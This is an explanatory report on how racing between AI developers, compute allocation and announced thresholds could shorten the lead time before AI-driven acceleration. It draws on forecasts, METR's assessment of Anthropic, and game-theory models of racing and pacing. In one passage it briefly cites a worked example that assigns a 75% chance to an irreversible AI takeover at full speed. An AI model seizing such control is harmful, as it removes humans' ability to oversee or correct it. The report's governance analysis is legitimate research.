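# How racing and announced thresholds can shorten the lead time before rapid AI acceleration

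## What is the lead time between automated AI research and rapid acceleration?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use their own systems to write code, generate training data and run experiments for the next generation of systems. Some researchers expect this to become a feedback loop, in which better AI does better AI research and progress becomes much faster than human researchers could make it. I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing, wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would bring on an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). People who hope to prepare for such an event want to know how long progress will take to speed up once AI has taken over a large part of the research, and whether anyone can change that lead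 time.

In an invented case, a developer finds in March that its AI systems can do all of its software engineering. It tells its government in April. Officials spend the spring checking the claim and arguing about what to do, and in July they settle on a policy. The developer's models keep improving at roughly the old rate until the following March, when progress speeds up sharply because AI systems have taken over the rest of the research.

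A milestone is an observable level of AI research automation. In the story, it is AI doing all of a developer's software engineering. Rapid acceleration means AI progress becoming much faster because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The lead time is the calendar time between the milestone and the start of rapid acceleration, which is twelve months in the story. Usable time is the part of the lead time left after a government has detected the milestone and decided what to do. The officials in the story took four months to do both, which left eight. A warning is the news that a milestone has arrived or is close, whether it reaches a few officials in private or everybody at once. A threshold is a stated date, or a stated level of capability, computing power or company size, at which a rule or commitment applies.

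Lead time is different from a lead over rivals, which is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of another. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the American lead over China in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. A country could have eighteen months of lead time but only a six-month lead over rivals, and that shorter lead might well determine how much of the lead time it dares to use.

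### How AI that improves AI could cause acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether better software alone could drive faster and faster AI progress, assuming the stock of chips stays fixed. Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or better software, which includes training methods, model architectures, data and the tools around a model. The paper holds the stock of chips fixed because more computing power eventually requires more chips and factories, which are slow to build, while better software does not.

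Automated AI research could lead to rapid acceleration. Once AI systems can do all AI research, a developer could run far more automated researchers on its chips than there are leading human researchers in the field. Those automated researchers could find ways to make AI run on less compute or do better research. The same chips would then support more research, and the next improvement would arrive sooner.

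However, researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later improvements take more research. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If each takes three times as much, it arrives in one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. Whether AI progress accelerates therefore depends on whether each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

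Forethought bases its answer on past rates of software progress. It cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Another, informal estimate is that the cost of running models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, though this includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months, between the two. It then compares software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it grew. If so, progress would accelerate once AI research is automated. A weakness of this comparison is that it measures effort by the number of researchers, which leaves out the fast-growing computing power they had for experiments over the same years.

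That omission matters because experiments need chips. An automated researcher with a hundred good ideas but only enough chips to test three is not much faster than a person in the same position. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take the compute-centred view further. The length of task AI systems can complete and the computing power behind those systems both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this and a model of how spending on compute feeds into better algorithms, they derive that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. On that view, a developer could automate all its researchers and still progress no faster than its supply of chips grew. But their model excludes a software-only explosion from the outset, so it can't show that compute is what limits progress, and they describe their experimental support as limited.

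Training time also slows acceleration. A new generation of models can take months to train, and automated researchers can't learn from a model before it exists, however many of them there are. Forethought replies to both objections that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so developers can shorten them as they go. This is plausible, but it implies that both constraints would still slow progress for a time.

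Bottlenecks also help explain why there would be a lead time after AI takes over the coding. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment, and scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results and deciding which ideas should get computing power. A developer that has automated only the engineering will produce code much faster, but its projects will then have to wait for chips and human judgment. The lead time is largely the time it takes for AI to become able to make those judgments too.

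### What people decide after the warning

Diminishing returns, experiments' need for chips, and training time are features of the technology. This report examines the claim that these factors determine only part of the lead time, and that decisions made after the warning determine the rest.

Once a developer has passed the milestone, it must decide how to divide its computing power between serving customers and research. One option the AI Futures Project proposes is for the government to require that at least 70% go to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The developer must also decide how soon a new model starts work on building the next one. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models this way before releasing them to the public. Under another AI Futures Project proposal, only models that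 had finished training about nine months earlier could do AI research. Finally, the developer must decide how much testing to do, who does it, and whether a bad result stops anything.

All of these decisions depend on what competitors do. A developer that is racing (developing as fast as possible because a rival might get ahead) can move chips from customers to research and put each new model to work the day its training ends. A developer that is pacing (deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance) can do the reverse, but it will worry about rivals who don't. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate as rapidly as they can, even developers who dislike the effects. Rivals could relieve some of that pressure by coordinating.

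Forecasters of very fast progress already accept that people's choices could slow it. Forethought describes what happens "by default", with companies pursuing their own short-term interests and nothing in society slowing them down, but adds that powerful actors might coordinate instead. How much time restraint would add remains an open question. Modest restraint could add a good deal of time if the feedback loop is weak, but might add only weeks if it is very strong.

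The best-known figure for this interval comes from the AI Futures Project, which puts the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at 1.5 years at full speed. This figure needs careful handling. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

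To show how a regulator might cap the risk that companies run each month, the group imagined a panel of assessors who believe that the interval is 1.5 years, that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover by AI, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40%. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1% a month per company. The group says that it is highly uncertain about the speed of such a transition and gives the numbers "for the sake of example".

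The figure also isn't an exact measure of the lead time. Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives well after rapid acceleration begins, so on the same assumptions the wait before acceleration starts would be shorter than 1.5 years. The choice of starting point matters as much. Forethought counts from the full automation of AI research, which comes later than automated coding, and thinks dramatically better systems could follow within months. This difference in starting points explains part of the gap between "months" and "a year and a half".

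### Where things stand in late 2026

Developers publish high figures for how much of their work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, according to Scientific American, though Anthropic also wrote of AI that builds its own successors, "We are not there yet". The newsletter writer therandomarchivist reports in the piece *2027* that OpenAI has rated one of its models "High" for AI self-improvement, and quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that his company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of self-improvement.

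However, code is only an input to AI research, and a company can merge eight times as much of it without its models improving any faster. For a long time, the available evidence could not settle whether models were improving faster. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) noted that most data came from benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI systems, and that nobody knew how well scores translated into real productivity. Participants in the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

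METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the speed-up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

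The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This is some evidence against the view that compute determines the pace, although it comes from one company over one year and uses a different measure from Whitfill and colleagues.

The estimated doubling in Anthropic's pace of model improvement is uncertain. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, using Anthropic's own version of a public index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave METR anything from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the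 models' abilities, and METR says that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot resolve this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the published version "is missing too much", and reports critics' worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation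 for its access.

A doubling probably doesn't count as rapid acceleration yet. Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions remain secondary, though METR saw signs that this may soon change. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and the gap between twelve and two suggests that much of an employee's speedup doesn't carry over to the company as a whole. In a sustained, self-feeding acceleration of the kind that Forethought describes, the rate itself would keep climbing, and one year of data from one developer can't establish that. METR did not see bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but said that its view of them had changed several times during the work and that it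 was not confident.

The doubling doesn't fit the invented story, in which progress holds steady until well after the milestone. At Anthropic, the pace appears to have picked up while people still direct the research. If that is right, rapid acceleration starts gradually, and part of the lead time may pass before anyone agrees that a milestone has arrived. Detection was slow here too, since the scores began to rise faster around October 2025 and METR's estimate became public thirteen months later. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Anthropic had published its own figure, at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR's. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads Anthropic's safety policy as containing a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that the company has already crossed. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against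 that policy.

METR's findings changed some forecasts substantially. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Those odds are hard to reconcile with the group's own example of a 1.5-year interval between Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If the latter arrives before 2028, either Automated Coder had arrived by the middle of 2026 or the interval is shorter than 1.5 years. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, is more cautious. It puts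 the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 below one half, with later dates expected if developers or governments choose to limit the pace.

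## How much does the lead time change when developers speed up or slow down?

Forecasts of the lead time usually assume that developers work at full speed throughout. Suppose that a developer has just passed a milestone and has 18 months of full-speed work left before rapid acceleration begins. That is close to the AI Futures Project's 1.5 years, but here it is only an illustration, as are the other inputs to the worked examples that follow. If the developer's speed never changes, then

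lead time = distance / speed

A developer that works 25% faster gets there in 14.4 months, and one that works at half speed takes 36.

If officials need nine months to respond to the milestone, the usable time is 9 months at the original speed, 5.4 if the developer works 25% faster and 27 at half speed. The 25% speed-up cuts the lead time by 20% but the usable time by 40%, because officials still need nine months to respond. At double speed, rapid acceleration would begin on the day they reached a decision. Officials who needed only three months would lose 24% of their usable time to the same 25% speed-up, so slower governments lose a larger share of their usable time when developers speed up.

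### When better AI speeds up the research

Constant speed is a poor description of a feedback loop. To add feedback, let A stand for the share of the distance covered, from 0 at the milestone to 1 at the start of rapid acceleration. Let the developer's speed be s × e^(kA), where s is its speed at the milestone and k is the strength of the feedback. Adding up the time that each small step takes gives the time from A1 to A2:

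time = (e^(−kA1) − e^(−kA2)) / (k s)

With k = 2, the developer is moving about 7.4 times as fast at the end as at the start. If we choose s so that the whole distance still takes 18 months, the first half of the distance takes about 13.2 months and the second half about 4.8.

With strong feedback, the timing of a slowdown matters a great deal. Halving the speed throughout adds 18 months, most of them in the first half of the distance. Halving it only in the second half of the distance adds 4.8 months, compared with nine in the constant-speed case. In general, halving the speed from any moment onwards adds exactly as many months as were left at that moment, and few are left once a developer has covered half the distance. Nine months in, when the officials in the example have decided, the developer has used half the time but covered only about 28% of the distance.

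Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their answer depends on the strength of the feedback, measured as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if making algorithms 1% more efficient leads to new improvements arriving more than 1% faster, counting the help that better AI gives to researchers. At exactly 1%, progress continues at a steady rate of growth, and below 1% it fizzles out. In the formula above, k is positive in the first case, zero in the second and negative in the third.

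Cunningham and colleagues estimate the elasticity by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much capabilities rise each time effective training compute grows 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmark scores. The third is how much extra research effort each point on the index brings, which has barely been measured. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

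Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so by their figures the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

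That was in September, and they also think the value of each point is rising. On 2 November, Anthropic added to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A prospectus lists whatever might later upset investors, so the word "may" commits Anthropic to little. Meeting the definition also wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that automating the research produces an initial speed-up in any case, and that progress can then slow again if the feedback is weak.

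Forethought puts the chance that software alone would drive accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. It cites an estimate that each doubling of cognitive effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The low end of that range implies no acceleration, and the high end implies a very strong feedback loop. The assumption that k = 2 is therefore one of many the evidence allows.

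### How much computing power matters

Suppose next that research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for it. A developer needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. If it cuts its research compute to a tenth, its speed falls to about 32% of its former level, and an 18-month lead time grows to about 57 months. The AI Futures Project's 5% ceiling on capabilities work would require a cut of that size from a developer that now gives half its chips to research.

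The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and Cunningham and colleagues check it only indirectly. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share spent on an input should equal the elasticity of research effort to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves about two thirds for computing power and everything else. That suggests an exponent of up to 2/3 for research effort, and a lower one for speed if parallel teams duplicate each other's work. They describe the main attempt to measure directly how well labour can replace compute as inconclusive.

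One reason to expect a higher exponent after the milestone is that AI researchers run on chips. A developer that loses chips then loses researchers as well as experiments, so the exponent could move towards 1. Budget shares are also a poor guide to the effect of a nine-tenths cut, because they reflect choices that companies made when chips were far more plentiful. The table gives the lead time in months for several exponents, starting from the same 18 months.

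| Exponent | A tenth of the research compute | 1.5 times as much | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 39 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| 1/2 | 57 | 14.7 | 12.7 |
| 2/3 | 84 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 180 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

The choice of exponent changes the effect of a modest speed-up by a few months and the effect of a deep cut by more than a decade. Any claim that a compute limit would add a specific number of years to the lead time therefore depends heavily on an exponent that researchers have barely measured.

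### How much faster could developers go?

A developer that is already racing can speed up only if it is holding something back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that the company will not limit its pace on its own. If that reading is right, any further speedup depends on how much Anthropic and other developers are still holding back.

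The most obvious way for a developer to speed up is to shift computing power from serving customers to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates how Anthropic divides its compute spending, using the prospectus and some of its own estimates. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier, and up to 7% went to free access. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's internal use of Claude.

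OpenAI appears to have more room. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and customers. Research had a larger share in 2024, when OpenAI reportedly spent $4 billion on training and research and $1.8 billion on customers, according to Epoch AI. In a separate profit calculation, Epoch AI assumes a 40% share for customers.

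If Anthropic used all its chips for research, it would have at most 1.5 times its current research compute. With an exponent of 0.5, the 18 months would shrink to about 14.7, close to the effect of the 25% speed-up in the opening example. OpenAI, starting from an even split between research and other uses, could double its research compute and shorten the 18 months to 12.7. After the officials' nine months, 5.7 months of usable time would remain in Anthropic's case and 3.7 in OpenAI's.

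However, both companies would have to give up all their customers, and Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything. The money would cover about 17 months of those bills, with nothing left for salaries, and lenders might well withdraw their credit long before then. A partial shift is easier to imagine. If Anthropic moved half of its customers' chips to research, a lead time of 18 months would shrink to about 16.

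Renting more chips is probably the likelier route, since it lets a developer keep serving its customers. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, compared with the roughly $6 billion it spent on training, research and internal use in the whole first half of the year. Some of the new capacity will have gone to customers, and Anthropic says that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Nolan notes that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely for this reason. Developers could still rent more, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

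A developer can also put new models to work on research sooner and in larger numbers, and developers are already doing so. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Companies don't publish how long they take to start using a finished model to help build the next one, so it's hard to tell how much more they could speed up this way.

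Shorter testing could reduce the lead time more than extra chips. Forethought puts the time needed to train a new leading model at about three months. Suppose each generation takes that long to train and then needs a month of testing before anyone may use it for research. Dropping the tests would shorten an 18-month lead time to 13.5 months, a larger reduction than Anthropic could get by moving all the chips that serve its customers to research. This is an upper limit because developers overlap their training runs, and many already use new models internally during testing, in which case the tests don't delay research.

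The largest reserve of chips is spread across rival companies, so using it would take cooperation or a government order. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 3.5 times what OpenAI had. If the five pooled their chips and divided them between research and customers as OpenAI does, 18 months would become about 9.6, and the officials would have less than three weeks. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. Merging five competing companies would also take months, which this calculation leaves out.

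A single developer that already races could perhaps go 10–40% faster, but it would have to give up a lot to reach the upper part of that range. Slowing down has no comparable limit, since a developer can always use fewer chips or stop.

### Jumps, bottlenecks and weak loops

The formulas assume smooth progress, but a single unexpected discovery could carry a developer over a large part of the distance at once. With feedback, a jump soon after the milestone would remove more usable time than one near the end, when progress is already fast. In the example with k = 2, a jump over the first quarter of the distance removes 8.2 months, while a jump over the last quarter removes 1.8.

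Bottlenecks weaken the effect of both racing and slowing down. Suppose six of the 18 months are training time that nobody can shorten or lengthen. A developer that does everything else 25% faster then saves 2.4 months instead of 3.6, and one that does everything else at half speed adds 12 months instead of 18.

Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI helps with some parts of the research but not others. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by 90%, the total falls by 45%. Further improvements to that process could never save more than half the total. Other gains are limited because software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. A government watching such a spurt might conclude that its lead time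 had run out, only for progress to slow again a few months later.

When k is negative, the loop is too weak to accelerate anything. Each step takes longer than the last, so there is no fixed distance to rapid acceleration. It happens only if something outside the loop causes it, and more chips are the obvious candidate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If that continued and speed followed the square root of compute, speed would double every year, and a developer would cover the original 18-month distance in a little over 12 months, even with no feedback and no decision to race.

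## Why might a developer speed up after a warning instead of slowing down?

A developer may speed up despite the expense because it would keep most of the gains from being ahead and bear only part of the danger. The developer with the most capable AI may win most of the customers, while a catastrophe would also hit developers that had been careful. Anyone who hears that a milestone has been reached learns that both the gains and the danger are closer. This gives a developer a reason to hurry and a reason to slow down, so the warning alone doesn't determine which it will do.

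Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each decide what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable during the period from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held every lab to the same share, set at the level that best served their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan counts only the labs' interests, not those of customers or anyone else, so racing leaves the labs themselves worse off.

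Gan attributes most of this haste to the contest for the prize. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. A lab that was merely impatient, and ignored the harm it did to the others, would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. In the model, the wish to win accounts for the rest because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes labs spend half their compute on research. If real labs spend that much because they think the danger is small, Gan would be wrongly attributing their haste to rivalry.

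### What developers know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competing teams that can trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

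A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

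| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

With μ = 2 and e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, regardless of its rival. The danger is therefore greatest when both teams are weak, which is uncommon. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stop its rival from overtaking, while a leader that is a full point ahead takes no risk. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams would be better off not knowing each other's capabilities.

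The right-hand column shows that the conclusion doesn't hold when the teams are less hostile and corner-cutting matters more. In that case, a race is safer when everyone knows both capabilities than when each team knows only its own. The model implies that the effect of a public warning depends on what it reveals about the gap between developers. News that one developer has reached a milestone with a rival just behind would make both take more risks, while news of a very large lead could make them take fewer.

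Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version a team with score k1 beats a team with score k2 with probability

e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and at very high m the better score wins for certain, as it does for Armstrong and colleagues. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that value a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. With more luck in the race, two closely matched teams gain little from a small cut in safety, so both become much more careful. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

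A warning could make the race look more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people think a race is more decisive when they expect research to move quickly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain, and the United States went on to spend heavily to build the bomb faster. Developers who hear that AI progress is about to accelerate might also come to see their race as more decisive, since a two-month lead matters little in normal times but could matter enormously during rapid acceleration. That would move them closer to the conditions in which knowledge about rivals does harm. This is an inference from a model of races between states, and the researchers chose its historical cases as illustrations, which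 are weaker evidence than a test.

### Two firms that can change speed at any time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never see what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can change course at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability rises at that speed. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Once that firm's capability exceeds the safety level, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, or the rate at which the disaster strikes, never falls as the gap widens.

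If A is a firm's own capability and B is its rival's, the firm earns e^(αA − βB) at each moment. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The firm wants to maximise

payoff = ∫ e^(−rt) × S(t) × e^(αA − βB) dt

where r is the rate at which it discounts future profits and S(t) is the chance that no disaster has happened by time t.

Suppose that both firms start level with safety and race forever. Their profits grow at rate α − β. If the hazard is a constant h, racing is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + h) to each of them. If both pace instead, developing at speed g so that they never pass the safety level, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)), which is at least as much as racing when

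h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The real hazard would change as the firms raced further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount, R, as it is under the changing one. The effective hazard equals 1/R − (r − α + β). They prove that pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, whenever the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

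With g = 0.4, α = 1, β = 0.6 and time measured in years, profits grow by about 49% a year if both firms race and by about 17% if both pace. The cutoff is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or a 21% chance of disaster within a year. Below the cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level with safety can't keep pacing together, because either would gain by racing.

A higher cutoff, at (1 − g)α, determines whether a firm should slow down when its rival is certain to keep racing. In the example it is 0.6, or a 45% chance of disaster within a year. Slowing down alone reduces the danger only if the firm is ahead, and only until the rival catches up. In the meantime the firm gives up 0.6 of growth in its own profits, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 0.6. When both firms slow down, each gives up the same 0.6 but avoids 0.36 of damage from its rival's progress, for a net loss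 of 0.24. When the hazard exceeds 0.6, therefore, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Between 0.24 and 0.6, both firms racing and both firms pacing are equilibria. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a small leader at the safety level, using different numbers. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then paces too, both firms are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make the leader race when it expects its rival to race.

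In this middle range, each developer's best response is to hurry if it expects the others to hurry, and to hold back if it expects them to hold back. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium they end up in, so the outcome depends on their expectations. A warning that everybody hears could change those expectations and lead developers to either speed up or slow down. This is an inference, since no one in the model receives a warning.

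A warning could also move the cutoffs. If it convinced both firms that a lead would bring in more money, and they raised their estimates of α and β by 20%, the cutoffs would rise to about 0.29 and 0.72. A firm that put the hazard at 0.25 would then always race, unless it also raised its estimate of the hazard. If the warning instead led to enough safety research to raise g from 0.4 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.16 and 0.4, and the same firm could pace.

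A warning could also fail just because it comes late, since existing systems that are ahead of safety remain dangerous during a pause. With a constant hazard of 0.4 and a discount rate of 0.5, two tied firms would be willing to wait up to about ten months for safety to catch up. About six months of racing beyond the safety level would create a gap that takes that long to close. Past that point they would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had been level with safety. A discount rate of 0.5 is steep for a company, but the model requires one above α − β, which is 0.4 here.

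### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Developers test and use new models before releasing them, so a rival can't be sure how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that each firm's capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a fixed time L after it develops them. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces at speed g can gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival notices. With L at six months and g at 0.4, that is 3.6 months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it will never close the gap, because no firm can go faster than speed 1.

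Racing by both firms is now an equilibrium at any lag, however short. Pacing is also an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but never if it is below the lower one. Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag, because a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger secret lead. With the same example numbers and a discount rate of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's equation gives a maximum lag of about one month for a hazard of 0.25, six months for 0.3 and 17 months for 0.4. For pacing to be an equilibrium, firms that think the hazard is only moderately above the lower cutoff would need to see each other's internal progress almost as it happened.

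This model assumes that a developer earns nothing from hidden capabilities, and that they pose no danger, until it deploys them. That assumption fits a chatbot better than a system that does AI research, which can speed up its developer's work from its first day of internal use. The temptation to race in secret after a milestone in automating AI research is therefore probably stronger than the model implies.

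Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is an early version of this.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop development only once, permanently, and that learn of each other's decision after a random delay. If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to notice and follow in time. They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

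When firms trust each other moderately, somewhat faster detection can make things worse. Each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A half-built monitoring system could therefore do more harm than having none.

### Why one model warns against information and the other against secrecy

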